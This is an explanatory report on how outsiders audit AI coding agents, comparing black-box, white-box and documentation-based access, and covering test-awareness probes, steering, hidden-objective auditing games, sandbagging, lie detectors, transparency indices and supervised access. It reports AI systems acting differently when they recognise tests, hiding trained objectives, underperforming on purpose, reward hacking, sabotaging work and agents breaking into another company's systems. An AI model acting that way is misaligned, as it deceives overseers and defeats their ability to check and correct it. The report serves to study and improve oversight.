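Published traces often don't show why an agent acted as it did or what it would do in another situation. Auditors try to answer such questions by independently testing claims about a system, such as a company's claim that its coding agent does not cheat. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares auditing to the way the US Environmental Protection Agency can test a car's fuel economy against the manufacturer's figures.

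What an auditor can find out depends partly on their access to the system. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several levels:

| Access | What the auditor gets | With a closed agent | With an open-weight agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can send inputs and read outputs | Yes | Yes |
| Grey-box | Also some internal information, such as word probabilities | Sometimes | Yes |
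| White-box | Weights, activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) and the ability to fine-tune | Only by private arrangement | Yes, with enough hardware |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, internal test results, records of use | Only what the company discloses | Only what the developer publishes |

Releasing a model's weights does not give auditors outside-the-box access, and they can have some of that access without being able to run the model. In 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three METR researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

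### One question about a coding agent

Suppose a company says that its coding agent never alters a project's tests to make bad code pass. An auditor who sees no such cheating still has to ask whether the agent behaves differently when it believes it is being tested. ("Believes" is shorthand here for an internal state that reflects recognition of a test.)

With black-box access, the auditor could ask the agent to fix the same bug many times, both in an obvious exercise and in what looks like a real company's project. If it cheats in 10% of the realistic runs and none of the exercise runs, its behaviour depends on the setting. But the settings will differ in other ways too, so the cause may not be that the agent recognised the exercise as a test. And if the agent behaves well in both settings, it may have recognised both as tests.

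Realistic settings are hard to build. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute tried to imitate Claude Code. The institute's team used Petri, an open-source tool in which one model simulates both the user and the computer for the model under test. They inferred Claude Code's tools and request patterns from intercepted traffic, and used sessions from the institute's own staff as examples of real use.

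On everyday tasks, the models could hardly tell the imitation from real sessions. The best was right 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But the key scenarios, which gave the agent a chance to sabotage AI safety research, still looked more like tests than the real sessions did. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of four models, but they warn that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident it wouldn't be caught.

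With white-box access, the auditor can look for the recognition itself. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, did this for six open-weight models, using 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. If *a*ᵢ⁺ and *a*ᵢ⁻ are the activations for the two prompts in pair *i*, the average difference is a direction inside the model:

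*v* = (1/16) Σᵢ (*a*ᵢ⁺ − *a*ᵢ⁻)

Projecting the activations for a new prompt onto *v* gives a score that is higher when the prompt looks more like ordinary use. At each model's best layer, a random message from a real user scored above a random question from an honesty test more than 70% of the time. However, real messages and test questions also differ in topic and style, so the score may partly measure those differences.

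The auditor can also steer the agent by adding a multiple of *v* to its activations while it works on an unchanged task. If steering towards "real user" makes the agent cheat more, the auditor has evidence about the cause that black-box tests can't provide. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier steering experiment. Researchers had trained a model to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) to Python code only during evaluations, and steering it towards deployment reduced this behaviour.

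Those researchers knew what they had trained into the model. With an ordinary agent, a steering effect is harder to interpret because the steering direction may represent more than one concept. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering gpt-oss-20b with sycophancy-related features raised its awareness of being tested about as much as steering with scheming-related features. Models can also learn to notice steering. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) fine-tuned seven models to detect it, and the best detected 95.5% of the interventions. Models without this training may notice far less, but an auditor shouldn't assume they notice nothing.

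Outside-the-box access can help explain how the difference arose. Heidari and colleagues compared published checkpoints of the Olmo 3 models, which are copies saved at successive stages of training. The smaller model showed signs of stated test awareness in 0.5% of its answers before fine-tuning and 3.7% after fine-tuning on example answers. The internal distinction between tests and real use was already present before fine-tuning. Auditors could not determine how the finished agent behaves from training data alone because, as Cen and Alur point out, the same data can produce many different models.

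Internal records can also show what an agent did when it misunderstood its situation. In a search that no outsider could have carried out, Anthropic checked its own transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the internet during tests, using Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious. In all four, Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

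### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that it isn't, and their case can be set out as follows:

1. A rigorous audit should find serious failures, including rare ones, and help explain them.
2. Auditors can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, so black-box tests can miss failures that need an unusual trigger.
3. A developer who knows the tests can change the system's answers to them without removing the underlying flaw.
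4. Outputs don't reveal which component caused a failure, and models' explanations of their own decisions are often unfaithful.
5. Weights let auditors search for failures more efficiently, study the model's internal workings and bring out dormant abilities by fine-tuning. Data and documents help them trace faults to their source.
6. Therefore black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit.

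An agent that never cheats in 300 test runs could still have a true cheating rate of about 1% on similar tasks, and its rate on other kinds of tasks could be higher.

The fifth premise depends on how well the tools work. Casper and colleagues have good evidence that white-box tools work for attacks, since some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from white-box work on open models. They acknowledge that methods for interpreting a model's internal workings are still imperfect.

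The benefit of extra documents is also uncertain. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test coding agents for reward hacking, defined here as using unintended workarounds on impossible tasks. When they gave the auditing model records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark, reward-hacking scores rose in all four pairings of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale. But the benchmark's abstract alone produced most of the increase. Giving the auditor an unrelated codebase to make its scenarios more realistic lowered the scores in two pairings, from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8. An auditor who reports little reward hacking should therefore say what information they had when they designed the tests.

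Cen and Alur give the best reply to Casper and colleagues. They argue that auditors need at least black-box access, because it yields evidence about the particular system people use. An auditor who downloads a model's weights gets none of the product's prompts, filters or tools. This is a serious gap for agents. All three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026 were outside the weights, so an audit of the weights would have missed them.

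But Cen and Alur go too far when they say that black-box results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice. They contrast AI systems with human recruiters, who could hide their prejudices from an auditor, but an agent that recognises tests could similarly hide how it usually behaves.

The two positions are compatible, since Cen and Alur accept that black-box access is sometimes insufficient. An auditor should query the live product to learn what it does, and examine the model inside it to learn why. Open weights let anyone with the necessary hardware examine that model, but only if the product runs on the published weights.

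### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic compared levels of access in an auditing game. They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to hide this. Four teams then tried to discover the model's objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. Goyal and colleagues add that access to the weights and training data led to success, while the team limited to an API failed.

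This is some of the most direct evidence for Casper and colleagues' view, but only one team had black-box access, and another team with the same access might have done better. The successful teams also had both weights and data, so the result doesn't show which of the two mattered. If the data mattered most, releasing weights alone would have helped much less.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) recreated the model on Llama 3.3 70B and published it with its training data. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, such as favoring film recommendations and unnecessary decimal places. They then rewarded it for exploiting most of these biases and trained it not to confess. Two black-box methods had revealed information about the original model's objective in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, and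 both almost always failed on the copy.

A white-box tool, the sparse autoencoder, was more promising. It separates a model's activations into features that people can try to interpret. One feature became active when the model added needless decimals, recommended films or exploited other biases. But the feature also responded to chemistry terms, and the researchers already knew the secret. They did not run a new game, so it is unclear whether auditors who didn't know the secret would have worked out what the feature meant.

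People can't replay such a game once they know the answer. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 models, each to hide one of 14 behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or hardcoding the answers to programming tests. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

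With only a chat interface, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. In each, a helper model wrote many varied prompts. The target then continued a piece of raw text, wrote the user's next message, or completed an answer whose first words the tool had supplied. White-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one easier group of models but lowered it by about 4 points on models with stronger training against confessing.

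These results weaken the case for white-box access, but they don't show that closed agents are as easy to audit. Having the model continue raw text or write the user's message requires control over the chat format, which a closed service normally applies on its own servers. The results also depend on how well one fairly small model investigates, and a human expert might make better use of the internal evidence.

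*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), by contrast, found that steering revealed substantial bias across four decision-making tasks, and that a standard black-box test often missed this bias. The method may work better for bias than for hidden objectives, because an auditor testing for bias already knows which concept to vary.

### Detecting manipulated answers

In a November 2026 study, Goyal and colleagues separately varied an auditor's access, data and computing power. In one of their three experiments, a dishonest developer answers a query by running the model on a different input and reporting that result. The auditor has to distinguish such answers from honest ones.

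When the auditor could see only the model's predictions, AUROC (the same measure as the flight study's AUC) stayed at about 0.50, no better than guessing, however much data or computing power the auditor had. Adding the numerical score behind each prediction raised it by 0.08 on average. Adding the last hidden layer (a stage of the model's internal computation) raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the first added 0.05, bringing AUROC to roughly 0.69.

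Each prediction was a plain yes or no, which could be the answer to almost any input. The activations retain some information about the input that produced them, so they may not fit the input the auditor sent if the two inputs differ.

These models were 1,500 small classifiers that each took five numbers as input, so the figure of 0.50 doesn't carry over to language agents. A coding agent's output refers to particular files and errors, so an auditor would easily notice a reply to the wrong task. A company could more plausibly deceive auditors by sending their requests to a better-behaved model, which the experiment did not test. For agents too, extra queries don't help when honest and dishonest services would produce the same outputs. An auditor with the real weights could rerun the query and compare the results, allowing for rounding and sampling.

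In another experiment, Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to recognise lies told by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. This test is closer to agents, though it still used single replies without tools. Without access to the models' hidden layers, detectors trained on 3,000 example transcripts reached an AUROC of 0.90. With access to one hidden layer, they reached 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Access to further layers added little.

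However, the detectors were trained on models instructed to deceive. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on that kind of lie but only 0.67 on other kinds. On one kind they did no better than guessing, and more access made them slightly worse. An auditor looking for an agent's unprompted lies would face the harder task of detecting lies unlike those in the training data.

The level of access hardly mattered in the remaining experiment, which estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. Those averages depend only on outputs, so more queries helped much more than access to hidden layers did. The same should be true of many simple questions about agents, such as how often an agent fixes a bug.

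### Hidden and visible reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. If a company hides this reasoning, auditors lose the most convenient evidence of how the agent understood its situation. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a reproduction of the Hugging Face break-in, includes a run in which the open-weight model GLM 5.2 can't fetch a file because a proxy server is broken. The model concludes in its reasoning that this must be a benchmark task, then tries hacks outside the scope of its assignment. An auditor who saw only the actions could not tell whether the agent thought it was solving a puzzle or attacking a real system.

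Souly and colleagues could read the full reasoning of the Anthropic models they tested but not of GPT-5. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases, and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. A count for GPT-5 would have missed any mention that appeared only in its hidden reasoning. A summary of the reasoning, like the one OpenAI provides in Codex, is only a partial substitute because it could leave out a passing remark about testing, and the auditor couldn't check whether it had.

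A model's remarks about being tested can change the outcome of an audit. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because it mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. If the model's reasoning had been hidden, the evaluator might have trusted the same results.

Visible reasoning may still mislead auditors, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Donnelly and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute's figures for two versions of Claude. Opus 4.5 spontaneously mentioned being in a test 11.0% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 2.3%. But when the institute asked the models afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. An auditor who relied on the mentions alone would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests. Asking afterwards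 isn't conclusive either, since the question may prompt a model to reconsider what it saw.

Developers can sometimes examine a model more deeply. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic reported that in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, its model Mythos Preview had privately considered that it might be in a test.

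Outsiders can compare an open-weight model's internal signals with its written reasoning. Heidari and colleagues did this for test awareness and found almost no relationship. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of test awareness, and the correlation between the internal score and what the model wrote never exceeded 0.19. For most of the models, a random direction did about as well. The models may have recognised tests without saying so, or the score may have measured something else. Steering along the direction used for the score did make several models mention testing more often, so it has some connection with testing.

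### What inspection still misses

Anyone can inspect published weights, but even a long inspection can fail to reveal that a model is hiding its abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed in tests. A second team had the weights and 160 person-hours to find those two, but could not yet train the models. It classified only one of the five correctly and suspected all three honest models. After 80 more hours, with fine-tuning allowed, it classified two correctly, which was still worse than chance.

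Fine-tuning on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both underperforming models. It also improved some of the honest models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding its ability. The first team had trained its models to evade detection, and models that learn to underperform by accident may be easier to detect.

Donnelly and colleagues tested whether current tools can detect when a model recognises a test without saying so. They trained the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its final answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention this recognition in its reasoning. The symbol marks which tests the model recognised, a record that Heidari and colleagues lacked. Donnelly and colleagues then applied ten detectors similar to Heidari's and two newer kinds of tool, one of which uses a second model to answer questions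 about activations. None could reliably predict from the activations whether the symbol would appear.

The answer key is less useful for agents. When Donnelly and colleagues ran the model without telling it whether it was in a test, the symbol appeared in 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. On two benchmarks of agent behaviour it appeared in 0.0% and 0.2%, and it stayed rare on both even when the prompt said the model was being evaluated. The original Qwen model wrote that it suspected a test in more than a tenth of its runs on one of these benchmarks, so the missing symbols probably don't mean that the trained model failed to recognise the tests. Even with an open-weight coding agent, all its activations and all its reasoning, an auditor may therefore be unable to tell whether the agent recognised the test.

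## Disclosure and supervised access without public release

A company can keep an agent's weights secret and still let outsiders learn a good deal about it. It can publish an account of how it built and tested the agent (transparency by document), and it can let other people examine the agent themselves (transparency by inspection). Releasing the weights lets anyone with the hardware inspect the model, but a company can also invite a few researchers to inspect it on the company's terms. If researchers could answer the important questions using published documents and invited inspections, there would be less scientific reason to ask for public release.

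### What developers disclose about 30 agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) records what developers had made public about 30 agents by the end of 2025. The 30 came from a pool of 95 candidates. Each had to be a product that people could use without programming skills, carry out at least three tool calls in a row on its own, and have a large audience or an important developer. They include Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Perplexity's Comet browser and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which businesses use to build agents.

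For each agent, Staufer and colleagues filled in 45 fields, such as its price, its owner, the model it runs on and how users can stop it. They used only public information and corrections from developers, and did not test the agents' behaviour. The same expert filled in a given group of fields for every agent, and a second person reviewed the entries. The developers had four weeks to correct them, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

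Staufer and colleagues classify 23 of the agents as fully closed. The other seven, which include Codex, had a public harness or framework.

The team found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. Of the 240 fields on safety, 135 (56%) were blank, compared with about 8% of the other fields. Safety fields were blank most often for business platforms (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat agents (44%). For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer had disclosed no results from its own safety tests. A blank doesn't prove that nobody tested the agent, since a developer may have kept its results private or published them in a language other than English or Mandarin.

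Developers usually report safety tests in a system card, a document that describes a system's abilities, its risks and how the developer tested it. Most cards describe only a model, so they can miss risks that come from an agent's tools, memory and permissions. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific cards for only four products: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Elsewhere in the paper they count only two, leaving out Codex and Claude Code, so the total evidently depends on how much information about the agent a card must include to be counted.

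### Claude Code's eight out of eight

Claude Code, a closed agent, was the only one of the 30 agents in the index with information in all eight safety fields. Manus and Moonshot's agent tied for last, with one field each. Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so researchers can inspect those models but not the one in Claude Code.

The Claude Code entry also shows how much the claims differ in what outsiders can do with them:

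| Safety field | What the index records | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Asks before editing files or running commands; Anthropic trained the model to refuse malicious instructions | The requests for permission and the refusals, but not the training |
| Sandboxing | Can write only to the folder where it started and the folders inside it | Any user can try to make it write elsewhere |
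| Risks evaluated | A section on agentic misuse in the Opus 4.5 system card | What the section covers, but not what Anthropic left out |
| Internal safety results | The same section | Similar tests, though not the original runs |
| Outside testing | A red-teaming benchmark from the company Gray Swan, in the same card | Only what Anthropic or Gray Swan publishes |
| Benchmark performance | The same card | Public benchmarks, while the model is available |
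| Bug bounty | Yes | The programme's terms |
| Known incidents | A cyber-espionage campaign | Reports from other investigators |

An agent with every field in the index completed is not necessarily safe. The last field, for example, counts as complete because people had reported a serious incident. The entries can also be brief, with the average completed field only 14 words long.

Half of Claude Code's safety entries rely on the system card for its model, Opus 4.5, even though the index's stated rule was to record information about the agent. If the team had done this for every product built on a well-documented model, some other agents would presumably have fewer blanks. The paper also omits Claude Code from its list of agents with documented outside testing. Anthropic does disclose more than most developers, but its perfect score partly reflects how Staufer and colleagues filled in the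 entries.

### Why documentation is not verification

To verify what a developer reports, someone else has to obtain evidence that would look different if the report were wrong. The sandbox claim is easy to verify this way, at least for the attempts a tester thinks of. It is much harder to verify a claim about how often the agent misbehaved in the company's own tests, because outsiders usually lack the tasks and traces, and sometimes the model.

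Developers can also make honest mistakes. For example, Anthropic's first tests of the length limits in Claude Code's prompt missed a loss in performance that broader tests later found, so a report on the first tests would have been wrong.

Documents also go out of date. The index describes Claude Code as of December 31, 2025, before the three changes that made the agent worse in spring 2026.

But inspection can't replace documents either. Model weights don't show what data workers were paid or how much energy training used. Detailed documents also give auditors specific claims to test, and give customers and regulators a basis for holding the company accountable if a claim turns out to be false.

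### Transparency scores for model developers

The best-known measure of such documents covers developers of models rather than agents. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclosed across 100 indicators, including the sources of their training data, their computing power, their safety tests and the effects of their products. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

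The average index score was just under 41, down from 58 in 2024. The drop overstates how much companies' behaviour changed, because Wan and colleagues had rewritten the indicators and added companies such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that wrote their own reports for the index and six whose reports the team had to compile. The seven that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher.

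However, some of the decline is real. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not, even though its overall score was among the highest. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model.

Developers that published weights did not reliably publish documents as well. Two developers of open models, IBM and AI21 Labs, averaged 81. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models have been far more influential, averaged 30. The eight developers of closed models averaged about 35, a figure inferred from the published averages. A researcher who chose Llama 4 or DeepSeek-R1 over a closed model would have gained the weights, but probably not a better account of how the developer made the model.

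### Ways to let researchers in

Letting people inspect an AI system without releasing it is usually called structured access. Toby Shevlane defined this as constructing "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user" to prevent the user from doing harm with the system or getting around the restrictions by copying or modifying it. A company's ordinary API is a simple form of structured access.

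In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published studies and interviewed researchers to find out how much access safety researchers need. Limited access had led some researchers to drop whole projects, particularly on behaviour that appears only in the most capable models. Others could run their experiments but couldn't explain the results, because they knew too little about the model's architecture or training. Most evaluations needed only the ability to send many prompts, preferably to a model the evaluator had fine-tuned, but work on models' internal mechanisms needed much more access.

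Bucknall and Trager proposed research APIs, which would give trusted researchers more access than ordinary customers get. Suppose an auditor wants to measure whether a closed coding agent recognises tests, using a direction *v* like the one Heidari and colleagues calculated for open models. Through a research API, the auditor could send the 32 contrasting prompts, have *v* calculated on the company's servers, and receive a score for each new prompt without downloading the weights. To steer the agent, the auditor would also need permission to change activations during a run.

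Three years later, ordinary commercial services still lack most of what Bucknall and Trager asked for:

| Recommendation in 2023 | Closed models in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make clear which model is answering and how the developer trained it | Companies name versions, but hidden prompts and training data remain secret |
| Show the model's probabilities for possible next words | Rarely available |
| Keep versions stable and available | Named versions can drift, and companies retire them |
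| Offer fine-tuning | OpenAI is closing its service to customers |
| Give access to families of related models | Companies sell several models at once, but outsiders usually can't tell how their training differs |

Approved researchers may get better terms in private, so the table describes what a team can count on when it has no special agreement.

A fine-tuning API is a narrower kind of access. The researcher uploads examples, and the company trains a separate copy of the model on them and lets the researcher query it. This is enough to test whether a little training brings out an ability that the agent had not shown. But the company chooses the training method, and Bucknall and Trager asked for more detail about it because researchers otherwise struggle to interpret the result.

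In on-site testing, researchers work on the company's premises or computers, where they can see material the company would never send out. METR did this in a six-day investigation at OpenAI. Researcher programmes are less intrusive and typically offer approved applicants free credits, higher usage limits or early access. Free credits from OpenAI and Google helped the HAL team pay for a public dataset, so a company can support open research without releasing its model.

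Researchers may also need legal protection, even if they use only an ordinary account. An auditor who repeatedly tries to make a coding agent steal a password looks much like a criminal doing the same thing, and the company could close the account or sue for breach of its terms. A safe harbour would be a public promise to do neither, as long as the researcher follows set rules, such as avoiding other people's data and reporting dangerous flaws privately first. Unlike the other arrangements, it would protect researchers the company has not selected.

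Bug bounties, in which companies pay people who report flaws, offer some of this protection. Staufer and colleagues found that 18 of the 30 agents had a bounty or another programme for reporting vulnerabilities. These programmes generally focus on security flaws, so they may not cover a researcher who studies whether an agent cheats on programming tests.

### The security risks of access

Companies have reasons to restrict access besides avoiding criticism. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) examined what could go wrong when outsiders evaluate a closed model. They work with the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. They drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including people from AI companies.

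They identify seven kinds of risk:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure of sensitive material
- stolen login details
- access that continues after it should have ended

Hurel and colleagues rate how serious each risk is for six types of access, from sending queries to reaching model internals, training data and computing infrastructure. The aim is to match protections to the type of access. An auditor who only sends prompts can't copy the weights, so they shouldn't face the same controls as one who works with the weights directly.

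The proposed controls include technical, procedural and contractual measures, for which the developer, the evaluator or both are responsible. They follow familiar security principles, such as giving people only the access they need and only for as long as they need it. The auditor with the direction *v*, for example, might get two weeks of access to scores from one model, which would run on the company's computers with every request logged.

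The severity ratings are expert judgements, not measurements of how often such leaks happen. Google supported the project. The paper deals only with closed models, so it doesn't cover whether a company should release its weights instead. Still, its account of the current stalemate is persuasive. Developers hold back access because they fear leaks, so evaluators lack the information they need for a good assessment. With shared rules, the two sides would no longer have to negotiate each case from the beginning.

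### Who chooses the auditors

Supporters of supervised access argue that it keeps most of the scientific value of openness without giving up control. Bucknall and Trager write that keeping models behind an interface makes misuse easier to prevent and gives governments and civil society more time to prepare safeguards. A company can close an abusive account but can't recall downloaded weights. Hurel and colleagues add that evaluators need access to some of the industry's most sensitive intellectual property, which no company would willingly hand to its competitors.

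Supervised access also lets researchers study the strongest models, which are closed and unlikely to be released soon. If a behaviour appears only in those models, supervised access today is more useful to a researcher than the weights of a weaker model. In the UK AI Security Institute's work with Claude, for example, Souly and colleagues read the full reasoning of models whose weights have never been public, then published their methods and their doubts about the results.

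The main objection is that the company controls the investigation. It can choose a friendly auditor, limit the questions, decide which version to provide and insist on approving the report. This can happen without bad faith, because a company that worries about leaks will prefer people it knows, and an auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason not to be difficult. METR's researchers could ask OpenAI only the seven questions agreed in advance, so they could not freely follow up on anything unexpected.

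Other researchers also have difficulty checking an approved auditor's result. If one team reports that steering makes a closed agent cheat more often, a sceptical team can repeat the experiment only if the company gives it the same access to the same version. The company may refuse, or may have retired the model. If the agent's weights were open, the second team could repeat the experiment without asking the company.

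Companies could meet part of this objection without releasing weights. An independent body could select the researchers, and the contract could let them publish after a short security review, even if the company disliked their conclusions. The company could also preserve the tested version and let a second team examine it if somebody disputes a result. Under these terms, supervised access could replace release for many audits of a particular product. It would still be a poor substitute for release in exploratory research, where hundreds of people try ideas that no committee would have approved and build on each other's modified models.

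### Government testers and hired auditors

Government institutes can provide testers whom the company doesn't pay. Hurel and colleagues report that the UK institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its American counterpart, a centre within the Commerce Department, also tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers.

The American centre is now a weaker source of public evidence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, says the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of the UK institute's. Former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three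 senior officials would move to the White House.

Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think closer ties could bring the centre more attention and money. Either way, outside researchers are worse off when the centre stops publishing. For example, other evaluators could learn from NIST's findings on cheating agents only because NIST had published them.

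The US government is also relying on auditors the companies hire themselves. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight signed in September by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.

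The accord had no deadlines until December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has now agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date. Stan notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

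The controls are relevant to agents because they are partly meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor could hardly check this from a system card, and would need traces from real use, details of the agent's permissions and probably a chance to test the controls. The promise to hire an auditor will mean much more if the contract provides this access and lets the auditor publish the findings.

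If an audit's findings are confidential, the public may learn only that the audit took place. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* warns that companies increasingly disclose information privately under voluntary commitments and recent laws, and argues that this can't build the trust that public transparency can. A confidential audit may still make an agent safer, because the company can fix what the auditor finds, but other researchers can't use the results as evidence.

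### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU AI Act legally requires some disclosure, though much of it is private. As adopted in 2024, the Act has four basic requirements for developers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation on training and testing that regulators can request, give information to companies that build products on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act gives the European Commission the power, from August 2026, to fine developers who break them.

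Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties if their licence lets people use, modify and share the model, and they publish the weights and information about its architecture and use. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The low transparency scores of DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba suggest that this limit on the exemption is sensible, since these companies had published weights without explaining where their data came from.

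The exemption does not apply to models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so the largest open-weight models can lose the exemption. Their developers must then also evaluate the models, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, as developers of large closed models must.

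Of the four basic duties, publishing a summary of training content is the most useful to researchers. However, the summary might show that a developer trained on public code repositories without showing whether the data included the bug an agent has just fixed. The technical documentation may contain more detail, but the Act gives the right to request it to regulators, not researchers. Hurel and colleagues point out that the Act regulates models and the systems built on them through separate mechanisms. An agent's harness, tools and permissions belong to the system, so even complete documentation of the model would leave much of the agent undescribed.

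## What researchers have learned from open agents, and whether it holds for closed ones

Researchers who have an agent's weights can retrain the agent, read its activations and change them while it works, without the developer's help. They have used this access to study why agents cheat and how they recognise tests. The most widely used agents are closed, so these findings are much more useful if they also hold for closed agents.

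### What researchers do with weights

In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined how published research uses eight families of open-weight models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3. For each family, they reviewed up to 100 of the most-cited papers that mention it in the title or abstract. Of these papers, 258 used a model in a way that required its weights. For comparison, Miller and colleagues collected 137 papers that used closed models, nearly all GPT-4 or Claude 3.

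They found eight kinds of use:

| Use | Share of the 258 papers | Possible with a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model for a task or subject | 67% | In a limited form |
| Examining weights, activations or architecture | 27% | In a limited form |
| Compressing a model so that it runs on less hardware | 27% | No |
| Other modifications, such as extending the context window | 16% | No |
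| Continued pretraining on large amounts of general text | 8% | No |
| Combining models or parts of models | 8% | No |
| Measuring how models run on different hardware | 1% | No |
| Prompting | Not counted | Yes |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers used a model in several ways. For example, one team in Singapore examined the layers of Llama 2 and Mistral models, found several that were critical for safety, and edited them to make the models resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training).

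The "limited form" is very limited. OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which Miller and colleagues used as their standard for comparison, accepted a 512 MB file of training data and a few settings. It reported some measures of progress, but researchers couldn't see what was changing inside the model. None of the papers on GPT-4 or Claude 3 involved fine-tuning those models, so Miller and colleagues looked elsewhere and found eight that involved fine-tuning OpenAI's older GPT-3 models.

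The study shows what researchers can do with model weights, but not how often those who choose an open model need them. Miller and colleagues left out papers that only prompted an open model, so all 258 remaining papers needed the weights. The models date from 2019 to 2024, before most of today's agents, and the mix of uses may have changed since.

### Training agents to cheat

Developers train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts programming tasks and receives a reward when its code passes the tests. If the tests have a flaw, the agent may learn to exploit it, a form of reward hacking.

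In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude models that learned reward hacking on the company's coding tasks also began to misbehave elsewhere, for example by sabotaging work or cooperating with malicious people. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where training in one narrow fault leads to harmful behaviour in unrelated situations. Outsiders could not investigate the cause because Anthropic keeps its training tasks and methods and Claude's weights secret.

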